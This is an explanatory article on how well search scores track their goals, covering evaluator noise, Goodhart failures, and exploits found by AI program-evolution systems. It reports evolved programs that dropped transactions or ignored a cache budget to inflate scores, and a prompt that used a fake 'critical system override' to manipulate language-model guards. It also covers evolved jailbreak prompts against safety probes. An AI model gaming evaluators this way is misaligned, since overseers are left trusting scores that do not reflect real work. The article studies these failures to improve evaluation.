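# How well a search's score tracks its goal: evaluation, promotion and the effects of mismatch

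## How a search evaluates and promotes its candidates

An iterated search proposes candidates, scores them, and promotes those with the best scores. The searcher then uses, copies or further develops the promoted candidates, which often become the starting point for another pass. Breeders improve livestock and chemists look for drugs this way. In artificial intelligence (AI), the candidates may be answers to a question, computer programs, plans or trained models.

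The *target* is the quality the searcher wants in the candidates, and a candidate's *true value* is how much of that quality it has. True values are usually impractical to observe while the search is running, so the search uses a *score*, a number that stands in for the target (a *proxy*). The *evaluator* produces the score, and it can be a test suite, a trained model, a human judge or a laboratory measurement. *Promotion* is the step that decides, from the scores, which candidates go forward, and one pass of proposing, evaluating and promoting is a *round*. The *fidelity* of a search is how closely the order and size of its scores, and the promotions it makes from them, match true values. More searching brings more of the target when fidelity is high, but may bring only higher scores when fidelity is low.

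### Propose, promote, act

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut breaks decision processes into three steps, and applies the breakdown to systems as different as parliaments and climbing plants. The process first proposes one or more candidates, generating them from its current state. It then promotes them, giving each more or less weight by some criterion. Finally it acts, turning the weighted candidates into something that happens in the world. A process can promote candidates by scoring each one separately or by comparing them directly, as a sorting procedure does when it ranks a whole set without giving any candidate its own score. When acting, some processes pick one candidate and discard the rest, while others keep several in use, as an ant colony does when it lays more scent on the better routes to food. If the outcome leaves the process able to run again, a new round starts from the new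 state.

Sourbut calls the analysis speculative, and it is defined loosely enough to include even a thermostat, as the degenerate case with one candidate. It is useful here because it separates steps that can each fail while the others work.

Natural selection is the crudest example. Mutation supplies variants roughly at random, and survival and reproduction evaluate them. Variants that leave more offspring become more common, which is promotion by shifting weights. The process has no intended goal, so the "target" has to mean a variant's expected number of offspring, and the score is the number it actually leaves. The two can differ by chance, as when a well-adapted animal drowns in a flood.

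A second example is *best-of-n*, in which a language model draws n answers to the same question and the search keeps the one with the highest score. The evaluator is often a *reward model*, which is trained to score outputs, usually by imitating human or other judgments. Promotion by comparison also works here. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) enter eight answers in a knockout tournament. In each match, several prompted models compare two answers, with each model judging a single aspect such as logical soundness, and the answer with more votes advances. In 14 of 15 pairings of answering model and task type, the tournament beat a reward model, yes-or-no approval by the same aspect checkers, and choosing the most common answer.

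Program evolution runs the loop over many rounds. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that all existing systems share. A database holds candidate programs with their scores. The system picks parents from it at random, favoring high scores, and a language model edits one parent or combines the ideas of several. A user-written evaluation function then runs and scores the new program, which joins the database. Many systems also divide the population into "islands" that evolve separately, to keep the programs from all becoming alike. The cycle stops at a time limit, a target score or a maximum number of programs.

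### Errors of evaluation and errors of promotion

A search can end up with a poor candidate because a score was wrong or because it chose badly from correct scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example of four answers to one prompt, with true values of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The table adds two invented sets of scores.

| Answer | True value | Scores with an evaluation error | Scores with no error |
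|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

With the faulty scores, a search that promotes the highest scorer picks B and gets 0.70, although A would have given 0.90. This loss comes from the evaluator, which scored A too low, and not from the promotion rule. If the scores are exact but the search accepts the first answer that scores above 0.65, and the model happens to write D first, the search gets 0.68. That loss is due entirely to the promotion rule.

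Landesberg focuses on ties. If the judge gives all four answers the same score, the search has to pick at random, with an expected result of 0.74. This loss comes from evaluation, since no promotion rule can recover an order that the scores do not contain. Ties are also common. In Landesberg's test on 5,000 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 was asked for scores from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Choosing the best of four by these scores captured 21% of the possible improvement over random choice. On 7,000 pairs, asking the same model which of two answers was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the captured share from 21.1% to 61.2%, which shows that the scoring scale had been losing much of what the judge could tell apart. Some of those pairs were deliberately easy, which inflates the figures, and the advantage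 did not always carry over to choosing among four.

Knockout tournaments mix the two kinds of error. If every comparison is correct, the best candidate wins regardless of the draw. But if the best candidate loses a match because of an evaluation error, the promotion rule eliminates it, whereas a round-robin would give it a chance to recover. Guan and Du acknowledge that a hard draw can eliminate a strong answer early, though they found this rare in practice.

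### Noise and systematic mismatch

Evaluation errors are of two kinds, which need different remedies. A candidate's score can be written as v + b + e, where v is its true value, b is *systematic mismatch*, an error that stays the same every time the evaluator runs on that candidate, and e is *noise*, a fresh error on each run that averages out to zero. Averaging k runs divides the standard deviation of the noise by the square root of k, so a hundred runs cut it to a tenth, but averaging leaves b unchanged.

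Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, make this distinction for evolutionary algorithms. A randomized simulation gives noisy scores, so running it repeatedly helps. But engineers often replace a slow simulation, such as an airflow calculation that takes ten hours, with a faster model fitted to earlier results. The faster model's error is fixed once it is built, so running it again on the same candidate returns the same wrong score. Engineers can correct this error only by running the slow calculation on some of the candidates. A measurement like this, which takes more time or resources but is more accurate and is used to check the score, is called a *trusted evaluation*.

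Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested both sorts of error in one experiment. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school math questions, and checkers of varying quality then picked one answer per question. A random pick was right 20.9% of the time. A perfect checker reached 77.2%, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 32. When Hou randomly flipped 10% of the perfect checker's verdicts, accuracy fell to 53.1%, and with 30% flipped it fell to 28.7%. A checker that tested only whether the answer had the required format scored 21.3%, about the same as a random pick.

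When few candidates are right, even a small rate of false acceptance can leave more wrong answers than right ones among those accepted. Suppose 2 of the 32 answers are right. With a 10% error rate, the noisy checker will accept, on average, 1.8 of the right answers and 3 of the 30 wrong ones, so an answer picked at random from those accepted is right only about four times in ten.

When each answer is checked only once, a very noisy check and a format check are about equally useless. Repeating the check reduces errors caused by noise. Taking a majority vote over fifteen independent checks of each answer would cut a 30% rate of wrong verdicts to 5%. Repetition wouldn't improve the format check, because it would return the same verdict all fifteen times.

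Real evaluators' errors are rarely as independent as Hou's coin flips. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that when a model judge wrongly accepts an answer, it tends to accept it again, and other judges tend to accept it too. So an error that looks like noise across many answers can recur every time the same answer is judged. Repeating an evaluation helps only to the extent that the cause of the error varies between runs. For example, model judges often favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, and rerunning the same prompt would preserve that bias. Guan and Du ask for each comparison in both orders and choose at random when the results disagree, which turns the fixed bias into noise.

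### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The usual name for trouble of this kind is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone leans on it for purposes of control. The phrase now covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort them into four:

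- Regressional: picking a high score also picks a high error. Time a hundred programs once each, and the fastest time probably owes something to a moment when the machine was idle.
- Extremal: at extreme scores the old relation between score and target no longer holds. An example in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) is a coding agent told to maximize test coverage, which writes trivial tests that run every line and check none of the logic.
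- Causal: someone raises the score by a route that does not pass through the target. A teacher who changes the grades has not taught anybody anything.
- Adversarial: another agent with aims of its own exploits the score. In the (possibly apocryphal) story from colonial India, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

In the simplest regressional model, the score is the true value plus a random error. The candidate with the top score is still the best choice, but its true value is on average lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. The other failures can be worse, because past some point a higher score may accompany a lower true value.

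Regressional failures include those caused by noise, which more evaluation reduces, and some caused by systematic errors in the score. If a reward model always adds points for a certain phrase that has nothing to do with correctness, selection will favor answers containing that phrase. The resulting shortfall looks the same as one caused by noise, but rescoring does not reduce it. Extremal, causal and adversarial failures are all forms of systematic mismatch.

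The four kinds of failure also arise under different conditions. Regressional and extremal failures can occur when a searcher only chooses among existing candidates. Causal failure requires someone to act on the thing being measured, and adversarial failure requires a second party. A best-of-n search whose model is never given the scores is therefore exposed mainly to regressional and extremal failure. In program evolution, the language model is typically given the parent programs' scores when it edits them, which makes causal failure possible. Such runs do produce *exploits*, candidates that score high through a gap in the evaluator.

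### Candidates that the search never proposes

Sourbut complains that discussions of search dwell on promotion and neglect where the candidates come from. Each step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, has only one candidate, the small change that lowers the error fastest. Because that candidate is usually good, gradient descent gets results comparable to those of natural selection far more efficiently. Moss and climbing plants both climb trees by local trial, but climbing plants do it much faster. Sourbut attributes this largely to their shoots' tendency to grow upward and toward light, whereas moss spreads in all directions.

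Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, state formally that a method that only selects can't be right more often than the candidate set contains a right answer. They drew five programs for each of 1,055 coding problems. All five were wrong on 117 problems with Google's Gemma 4 31B and on 215 with the older Qwen3-32B. An existing selection method already came within 1.3 percentage points of the limit for Gemma and 1.0 for Qwen. A perfect evaluator could therefore have added only about a point, while the sets with no right answer lowered accuracy by 11 and 20 points. When Tomihari and Ichikawa fed the evaluator's criticisms back to the model and asked for new programs, they recovered only 18 of the 117 problems and 7 of the 215, but selection alone would have recovered none.

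Better proposals can also reduce the number of evaluations a search needs. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the language model that writes the programs also runs its own experiments between official evaluations. On two heuristic-design tasks, with three language models, this system produced better programs than the same system with experiments switched off. Both versions used the same official evaluator, so the gain came from what the model proposed. The version with experiments also matched the final quality of the comparison systems after far fewer evaluations, at comparable cost.

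Some searches generate good candidates but fail to promote them. In Hou's experiment, the candidates included a right answer for 77% of the questions, but taking the most common answer found it for only 45.5%. Selection by Landesberg's judge captured only about a fifth of the available improvement. How much a round gains depends on fidelity, on how widely the candidates' true values vary, and on *selection intensity*, which is how far the promoted candidates' mean score lies above the average, in standard deviations. To find out whether generation or selection is limiting a search, the searcher can run a trusted evaluation on every candidate from a sample of rounds, and count how often a good one was present and how often the search promoted it.

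## Stating the target and finding what the score fails to check

If an evaluator leaves out part of the target, the search does not favor candidates that have that part, and some may score higher by lacking it. The first task is therefore to write the target as a list of conditions and mark which ones the evaluator tests. A condition can be missing from any of the three things that a searcher fixes when setting up program evolution, which *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) lists as the cases on which each program runs, the rule for rejecting an output as invalid, and the score.

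One example is a program that orders database transactions so that a batch finishes as soon as possible. The table lists what a user would expect of the program and what the evaluator in one published benchmark tests.

| Condition | Does the evaluator test it? |
|---|---|
| The schedule finishes early | Yes, this is the score |
| No transaction appears twice | Yes |
| Every transaction in the batch appears | No |
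| The program also works on new batches | Partly, because the evaluator draws batches at random |

Covering the whole batch is so obvious a requirement that nobody would think of mentioning it to a human scheduler.

### A scheduler that skipped its work

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) came across this gap in *Evolution or Illusion* while studying whether comparisons between program-evolution systems hold up when the amount of search changes. They gave three systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, the same language model and evaluators and ran them on five tasks. On each task, each system made forty independent runs (or "seeds") of 200 rounds, for a total of 8,000 proposed programs. From the logged scores, they could calculate the expected best score for fewer or shorter runs without searching again.

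The transaction score is 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time the schedule takes, so an empty schedule would score 1,000,000 if it passed the validity check. The test used three batches of 100 transactions. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300, with a makespan of 227 and a score of 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one transaction from each batch, which cut the makespan to 46 and raised the score to 21,277. OpenEvolve's best program completed two batches but left out about 45 transactions from the remaining one, and scored 4,973. All three programs passed the validity check.

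The amount of search also changed which system looked best. These are the expected best scores for two of the tasks (Cloudcast, in thousandths, rewards cheap plans for sending data between cloud computing sites):

| System | Cloudcast, 1 run | Cloudcast, 40 runs | Transactions, 1 run | Transactions, 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 4,255 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 4,229 | 4,973 |
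| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 4,766 | 21,277 |

A ranking from a single run can mislead even when the evaluator has no known flaw, because some systems gain more than others from extra attempts. On Cloudcast, where Oved and colleagues report no exploit, EvoX went from last to first. On a geometry task, AdaEvolve led after one run and EvoX led after forty.

The rankings on the transaction task mean very little. OpenEvolve overtakes EvoX with a program that drops part of the work, and AdaEvolve's lead after one run probably comes from the exploit too. That single-run figure averages all forty runs, two of which used the one-transaction trick. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, which is worse than either rival. Oved and colleagues kept the official scores so that readers could compare them with earlier work, and they acknowledge that the leaderboard on this task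 partly reflects how much work a program drops.

### Why larger searches find more exploits

Suppose each run finds an exploit with probability p, independently of the others. One run misses it with probability 1 − p, and k runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one run finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs found the one-transaction trick, which suggests that a single run has about a 5% chance of finding it. At that rate, the chance that at least one run finds it is 14% with three runs, 40% with ten, and 87% with forty. Researchers in this field usually report one run per system and sometimes up to three, so most of them would have seen nothing wrong.

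The search keeps the highest-scoring program, so it has to find the exploit only once for the exploit to be selected. Legitimate improvement on this task was slow, and EvoX's expected best score was only 3% higher with forty runs than with one. The exploit scored almost five times as much as the best complete schedule, so more searching for good schedules will not replace it.

AdaEvolve's expected best score on this task peaked at 40 of the 200 rounds, so the remaining 160 would have been better used on new runs. Oved and colleagues count the discovery of the flaw as an argument for running many seeds, since a larger search also tests the evaluator. That benefit depends on somebody reading the winning program, because anyone who looks only at the score will mistake the flaw for a breakthrough.

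The same formula shows that a clean pilot proves little. If k runs turn up no exploit, the 95% upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k when k is large. Three clean runs rule out only values of p above about 63%, and forty rule out only values above about 7%. An exploit with a p of 7% would almost certainly turn up in a search of a hundred runs.

AdaEvolve found the one-transaction trick in only two of forty runs, so its true p could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. The value of p also depends on the model, search system and evaluator. None of EvoX's forty runs found the trick, although EvoX used the same language model and faced the same faulty check. A stronger model may have a higher p, as may one that learned in training how graders work. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, so it does not apply when runs pass programs to one another.

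### Conditions that other evaluators left out

Unlike the transaction programs, which scored well by returning too little, a program in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored well by keeping too much. A language model stores intermediate results for every token (word or piece of a word) of a long prompt, and this store, the key-value cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. Poudel and colleagues evolved programs that choose which entries to keep. The target was accurate answers from a cache of limited size, but the evaluator measured accuracy without checking the size. One mutation deleted the code that cut the list of entries to the permitted length. The program then kept the entire cache, which made the task easier, and got an artificially high score.

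They fixed the evaluator by making it check each output before scoring it. A program that selects individual tokens must now return exactly the permitted number of entries, with no repeats and none out of range. If the output breaks any of these requirements, the evaluator treats it as invalid and gives it no quality score. The requirements are looser for programs that select whole blocks of tokens, because their totals do not divide evenly. For these programs, the evaluator relies on the block-selecting code to keep to the budget.

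A score can miss part of its goal even in mathematics, where conditions are exact. Google DeepMind (2026) credits its AlphaEvolve system, which OpenEvolve imitates, with better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, a classic problem in combinatorics. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. But the mathematicians also describe a "cheating phenomenon", caused partly by the way a computer tests conditions on continuous objects.

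Many of these problems ask for a function that satisfies some condition everywhere, such as never being negative. A computer can't test infinitely many points, so the evaluator tests a grid of them. Suppose it checks whether a function is negative at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) is zero at those points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted, the evaluator calculated an integral numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with a wildly irregular function that exploited the approximation to get impossibly high scores. They say that if they tried again they would restrict candidates to bounded step functions with fixed step sizes, as they did in related problems where the search improved on the known results.

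When an evaluator contains a language model, a program can also raise its score by manipulating that model. In a side experiment, Georgiev and colleagues evolved programs to solve a logic puzzle in which three guards, some of whom lie, stand before three doors with prizes of $0, $100 and $110. Cheap language models played the guards. The search soon found a logically perfect strategy, which should have won $110 every time but averaged only $83 because the models made mistakes on convoluted questions. Later programs reworded the questions. The last one earned the full $110 by telling the guard that a "critical system override" was in effect and that it must answer truthfully, which the score allowed because it did not check whether the guards stayed in character.

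A surprising score may also be correct. In another problem, the same mathematicians believed they knew exactly which constants made an inequality true, and they used AlphaEvolve to confirm it. The results pointed to a larger set of constants. The mathematicians then found they had overlooked a consequence of one of their conditions, that the roots of the polynomial add up to zero. They conjectured two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved. An unexpected result is a reason to inspect both the candidate and the statement of the target, since either may be at fault.

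In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve in safety work at Google DeepMind. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to spot users asking for help with cyberattacks. In one set of experiments, they evolved prompts meant to get past such safeguards. Some of the prompts were so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted the missing responses as successes. Counting them as failures reduced the problem.

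They also evolved the probes themselves, scoring about 2,500 designs by a weighted error rate that left out some kinds of test, including jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards). Weighted test error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, which closed about half the gap between the starting design and the best possible probe. But on one collection of known jailbreaks, the evolved probe missed 11.3% of attacks, compared with 2.4% for the starting design. On a second set, which a language model had written for the study, it missed 27.6%, compared with 43.4% for the starting design. These results are for one selected version of each probe, and the study's error bars are wide, but they illustrate that a quality left out of the score can get better or worse without the score showing which.

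Noise also caused some trouble. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement came partly from lucky random starts in training, and the evolved probes did worse on the test data than expected from their search scores. Training each design several times per evaluation reduced the problem. They advise starting with a short search, comparing its results on measures that the search does not optimize, finding out why those measures lag behind, and only then running a longer search.

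In these cases, programs returned too little, too much or nothing. Whoever runs a search can test the evaluator on such outputs by hand before starting. Testing it on a schedule with one transaction, a cache with nothing removed and a server that doesn't answer would have exposed three of the flaws described here.

### Scoring the wrong unit

An evaluator can measure the right quality accurately but measure it in the wrong thing. Egg producers want a high yield from a whole cage of hens, but breeders have traditionally chosen the individual hens that lay the most. Those hens may not produce the highest yield as a cage if they harm their neighbors, and hens in crowded cages peck each other, sometimes to death.

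If a hen changes her own egg yield by d and the yield of each cagemate by s, she changes the total for a cage of n hens by d + (n − 1)s. For example, if an aggressive hen lays 20 more eggs than average by driving others from the food, and each of her eight cagemates lays 5 fewer as a result, the cage loses 20 eggs overall. Selecting individuals on their own records would still promote her, because her own record is 20 eggs above average, and each generation would have more hens like her.

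The geneticist William Muir tested the alternative in an experiment that began in 1982, and published the results in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996). Muir housed each family of hens with the same father together in one cage, and selected or rejected the whole family on the cage's performance. An unselected line lived in single-bird cages for comparison. These are the annual figures for the selected line:

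| Measure | Generation 2 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |

Mortality in the shared cages fell to about 9.1%, the rate among unselected hens that lived alone. The average number of days survived doubled, while the rate of laying rose by about a third, so most of the gain in eggs came from survival. A score that counted only the laying rate of living hens would have missed most of the improvement.

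The unselected line lived alone, so these figures can't separate the effect of selection on the change between generations from the effect of different conditions in different years. In a companion study, Craig and Muir (1996) put several lines in the same twelve-hen cages, with their beaks untrimmed. About 20% of the group-selected hens died, compared with 54% of unselected hens and 89% of a commercial line selected on individual performance. The comparison with unselected hens is strong evidence that selecting whole cages worked. The commercial line also had a different ancestry, so its mortality is weaker evidence against selecting individuals.

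A version of this problem arises in program evolution when one program returns many outputs. In *RadonBench* (2026), a set of search problems in geometry, each evolved program can return up to 32 arrangements of points. The evaluator gives the program the score of its best arrangement and never combines results from different ones. If it combined the validity of one arrangement with the score of another, a program could get credit for a result that none of its arrangements achieved.

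### What each repair costs and misses

Once a searcher suspects that a condition is missing, there are several ways to cover it.

| Repair | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check of a condition | Usually very little per candidate | Conditions that nobody has written down |
| Formal proof | High, and some results are too hard to prove | Any difference between the theorem and the target |
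| Held-out cases | One more evaluation for each case | Exploits that work on every case |
| Second reviewer | A model session or a person's time for each candidate | Exploits the reviewer does not recognize |

The transaction benchmark needs only an exact comparison of the scheduled transactions with the batch. Such checks are safest when the program under test has no part in them. *RadonBench* allows only four functions to evolve, and after the program finishes, separate code recalculates the validity and score of everything it returned. *RadonBench* also requires whole-number coordinates, which avoids rounding errors that a program might exploit.

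Exact checks can be slow when the condition covers a continuous range. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues wrote both a fast evaluator with ordinary rounded arithmetic, which they describe as leaky, and a slower one with exact fractions. Another option is a cautious approximation. When they searched for the largest solid object that can get around two corners in a corridor, they counted only the small cells of space that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the journey. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, although their best estimate was 1.84. The method undercounts the volume, but no candidate can raise its score by exploiting that error.

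A formal proof covers every case. For one family of problems, AlphaEvolve found a construction, a second AI system proved that it worked, and a third translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In 2025 this worked only for fairly simple proofs. The three-dimensional case succeeded, but the four-dimensional proof used the theory of elliptic curves, and the mathematicians had to check it by hand. A proof also establishes only the statement that someone wrote. For example, a proof that a schedule contains no repeated transaction would hold even for AdaEvolve's three-transaction program.

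Held-out cases expose programs that work only on the cases used for scoring. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a way to tile an n-by-n grid for every n, but scored it only on values of n that are perfect squares. The resulting program was optimal for those values and inconsistent for others. Poudel and colleagues evolved a cache policy while discarding 12% of the entries. It performed well at that level, but fell about 20 points behind existing methods at 25% and about 40 points behind at 83%. They then moved the search to the heavy compression they cared about and changed the information available to the programs. New cases would not have exposed the transaction exploit, because a program that schedules one transaction from any batch will do so on every new batch. AdaEvolve's program kept its enormous score when Oved and colleagues re-evaluated it on fresh random workloads.

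A reviewer can catch a flaw that nobody anticipated. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system with such a reviewer. After the evaluator scores a program, a second AI agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper bars suspect programs from becoming parents. It draws 70% of its parents from the top fifth by score, so an exploit with a huge score would otherwise have many descendants.

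Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on fitting 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best known answers are about 2.636. Without the reviewer, runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex recorded scores above ten billion. When included, the reviewer flagged 7.8% of that model's programs, or 16.6% when the model could also consult the record of earlier attempts. It flagged none from the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. The researchers conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. That is plausible, but they compared only two models, with two runs per condition, and counted only the exploits that the reviewer noticed. The reviewer was itself GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, so it may have missed some exploits in programs written by the same model.

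Their results do not support their further conclusion that the reviewer improved the search with the stronger model. Every run had the same budget of 40 million tokens, so using tokens for review meant fewer programs, 338 instead of 452 in one comparison. After they discarded all scores above 3 from the unreviewed runs, the best valid result was 2.63599 with or without review. When the model could consult earlier attempts, the reviewed runs did slightly worse, 2.63110 against 2.63599. With the cheaper model, where the reviewer found nothing to bar, review lowered the best score from 2.63586 to 2.62721. The exploits evidently did not stop the unreviewed runs from finding good packings.

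The cutoff of 3 removed every score in the billions, and it can't reject a valid packing. The circles lie inside a square of area 1 and do not overlap, so the radii of 26 circles can't add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. A program that falsely reported 2.70 would pass this test, but an exact check would catch it by testing whether every circle lies inside the square and whether any of the 325 pairs overlap.

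When a condition is as easy to compute as this one, checking it exactly on every candidate is a better use of effort than relying on a reviewer. Review is more useful for finding conditions that nobody has written down, and a searcher can keep it manageable by reviewing only the candidates that pass the less demanding tests and score unusually well. When a reviewer finds an exploit, the searcher can add the missing condition to the exact checks, as Poudel and colleagues did with cache length, and apply it to every later candidate with almost no extra work.

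## Measuring how well the score tracks the target

An evaluator that tests every known condition can still score candidates inaccurately. To measure the error, a searcher runs a trusted evaluation on a sample of candidates and compares the results with the scores. Trusted evaluations take too many resources to run on every candidate, so the sample may be only 200 out of many thousands. What the searcher can learn from those 200 results depends on which candidates are in the sample and which measure the searcher calculates.

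### Measures for scores and for pass-or-fail checks

| Measure | Definition | Use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How closely score and true value follow a straight line, from −1 to 1 | A numerical score and a numerical target |
| Rank correlation | The same calculation on ranks instead of values | A numerical score that the search uses only for its order |
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs that the score puts in the right order (50% is chance) | A numerical score, or a judge that compares two candidates |
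| AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Chance that a random right candidate outscores a random wrong one | A numerical score and a right-or-wrong target |
| False-positive rate | Share of wrong candidates that pass | A pass-or-fail check |
| False-negative rate | Share of right candidates that fail | A pass-or-fail check |

These measures can disagree. In the first section's example, where a judge underrated the best of four answers, half the pairs are in the right order, the rank correlation is −0.2 and the ordinary correlation is −0.54. Ordinary correlation is lowest because only it reflects how much better the best answer was than the others.

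Even with a respectable correlation between scores and true values, many pairs are ranked in the wrong order. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs ranked correctly) is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This is 67% for a correlation of 0.5 and 75% for 0.71.

Overall accuracy is a poor summary of a pass-or-fail check when right candidates are rare. If 2 of 32 answers are right, a check that rejects everything is 94% accurate. The false-positive rate also affects the share of accepted answers that are right more than the false-negative rate does. With both rates at 10%, as in the first section's example, that share is about 38%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% raises it to about 86%, whereas cutting the false-negative rate to 1% raises it only to 40%.

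All these measures should compare only candidates that compete with each other. Suppose a score is high for every answer to an easy question and low for every answer to a hard one. It will correlate well with correctness across all questions, but it is useless for choosing among answers to the same question. The searcher therefore needs at least two labeled answers per question. Labeling four answers to each of 50 questions gives 300 pairs, although pairs that share an answer are not independent evidence.

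Picking the best of several candidates is also harder than ordering a pair. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, counts a success only if the preferred answer outscores all three alternatives. In *PRMB* (2026), which tests reward models on counseling dialogue, the model with the best pairwise accuracy, 86.5%, put the preferred reply first only 67.0% of the time. A language-model judge had a lower pairwise accuracy, 78.0%, but put the preferred reply first more often, 73.4% of the time. Anyone who plans to promote one candidate from many should directly measure how often the score ranks the best one first.

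### Repeating evaluations to separate noise from mismatch

A score can correlate poorly with the target because of noise or systematic mismatch. Repeating the evaluation on the same candidates shows how much is noise, and it doesn't require trusted labels.

The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance across candidates that repeats from one evaluation to the next. If the score is v + b + e, where v is the true value, b is the systematic mismatch and e is noise, then reliability is the variance of v + b divided by the variance of v + b + e. Two evaluations of the same candidates have the same v + b but independent noise, so the correlation between them estimates the reliability.

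Noise adds to the score's variance but not to its covariance with the target. It follows that

correlation of score with target = √reliability × correlation of (v + b) with v.

The last factor can't exceed 1, so the correlation with the target can't exceed the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.5, the correlation can be at most about 0.71.

Averaging k evaluations changes a reliability of R to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). With R = 0.5 and k = 4, the reliability becomes 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, and the ceiling on the score's correlation with the target rises to 0.89. The last column below shows the actual correlation when the part of the score that repeats across evaluations, v + b, has a correlation of only 0.6 with the target.

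| Evaluations averaged | Reliability | Ceiling | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The ceiling goes to 1, but the actual correlation stops at 0.6 because averaging leaves systematic mismatch untouched. A searcher can run this calculation backward. If the trusted labels show a correlation of 0.42 and the reliability is 0.5, dividing 0.42 by 0.71 gives about 0.6, which is the most that repetition could ever achieve. Anything beyond that requires a different evaluator. (Noise in the trusted evaluation lowers the measured correlation too, and the searcher can correct for it in the same way.)

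For language-model judges, mismatch often seems to be a larger problem than inconsistency. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined essay scoring by twelve models. Nine reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single scoring and the other three with two, but each model's scores were wrong in its own direction. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with test-retest agreement of 0.992. It was also among the most biased by answer order, and its verdicts were consistent because it favored the same position every time.

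Rerunning an LLM judge on the same prompt measures only the randomness in the model's sampling, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out. Testing whether verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions requires varying that wording, and measuring error rates requires trusted labels.

Papers also disagree about what a reliability figure means. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats 0.7 as the minimum acceptable value and regards a model with low reliability as basically unfit to judge. *Three Ways* objects that the figure depends partly on how varied the scored samples are, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose the repeating part of the score and the noise each have a variance of 1, which gives a reliability of 0.5. Among candidates that differ half as much, the repeating part has a variance of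 0.25, and the same judge's reliability falls to 0.2. Reliability measured on a varied test set will therefore overstate reliability among the similar candidates of a single round, where it may fall further as the search continues and the candidates become more alike.

### Why an overall average can mislead

All the measures so far average over the whole range of candidates, but selection uses only the top. The winner of a best-of-64 search comes from the top 1% of candidates 47% of the time (1 − 0.99^64). Only about 2% of random pairs include one of these candidates, so even if the score ordered all those pairs wrongly, pairwise accuracy would fall by at most two percentage points.

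In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) had a reward model score 256 answers to each of 500 math problems, and varied what the model was given besides the answer. Its rank accuracy (how well it ordered the answers overall) was similar with a shuffled version of the question (0.613) and with no question at all (0.581). But the top-scoring 1% of answers were right 2.3 percentage points more often than average with the shuffled question, and 3.1 points less often than average with no question.

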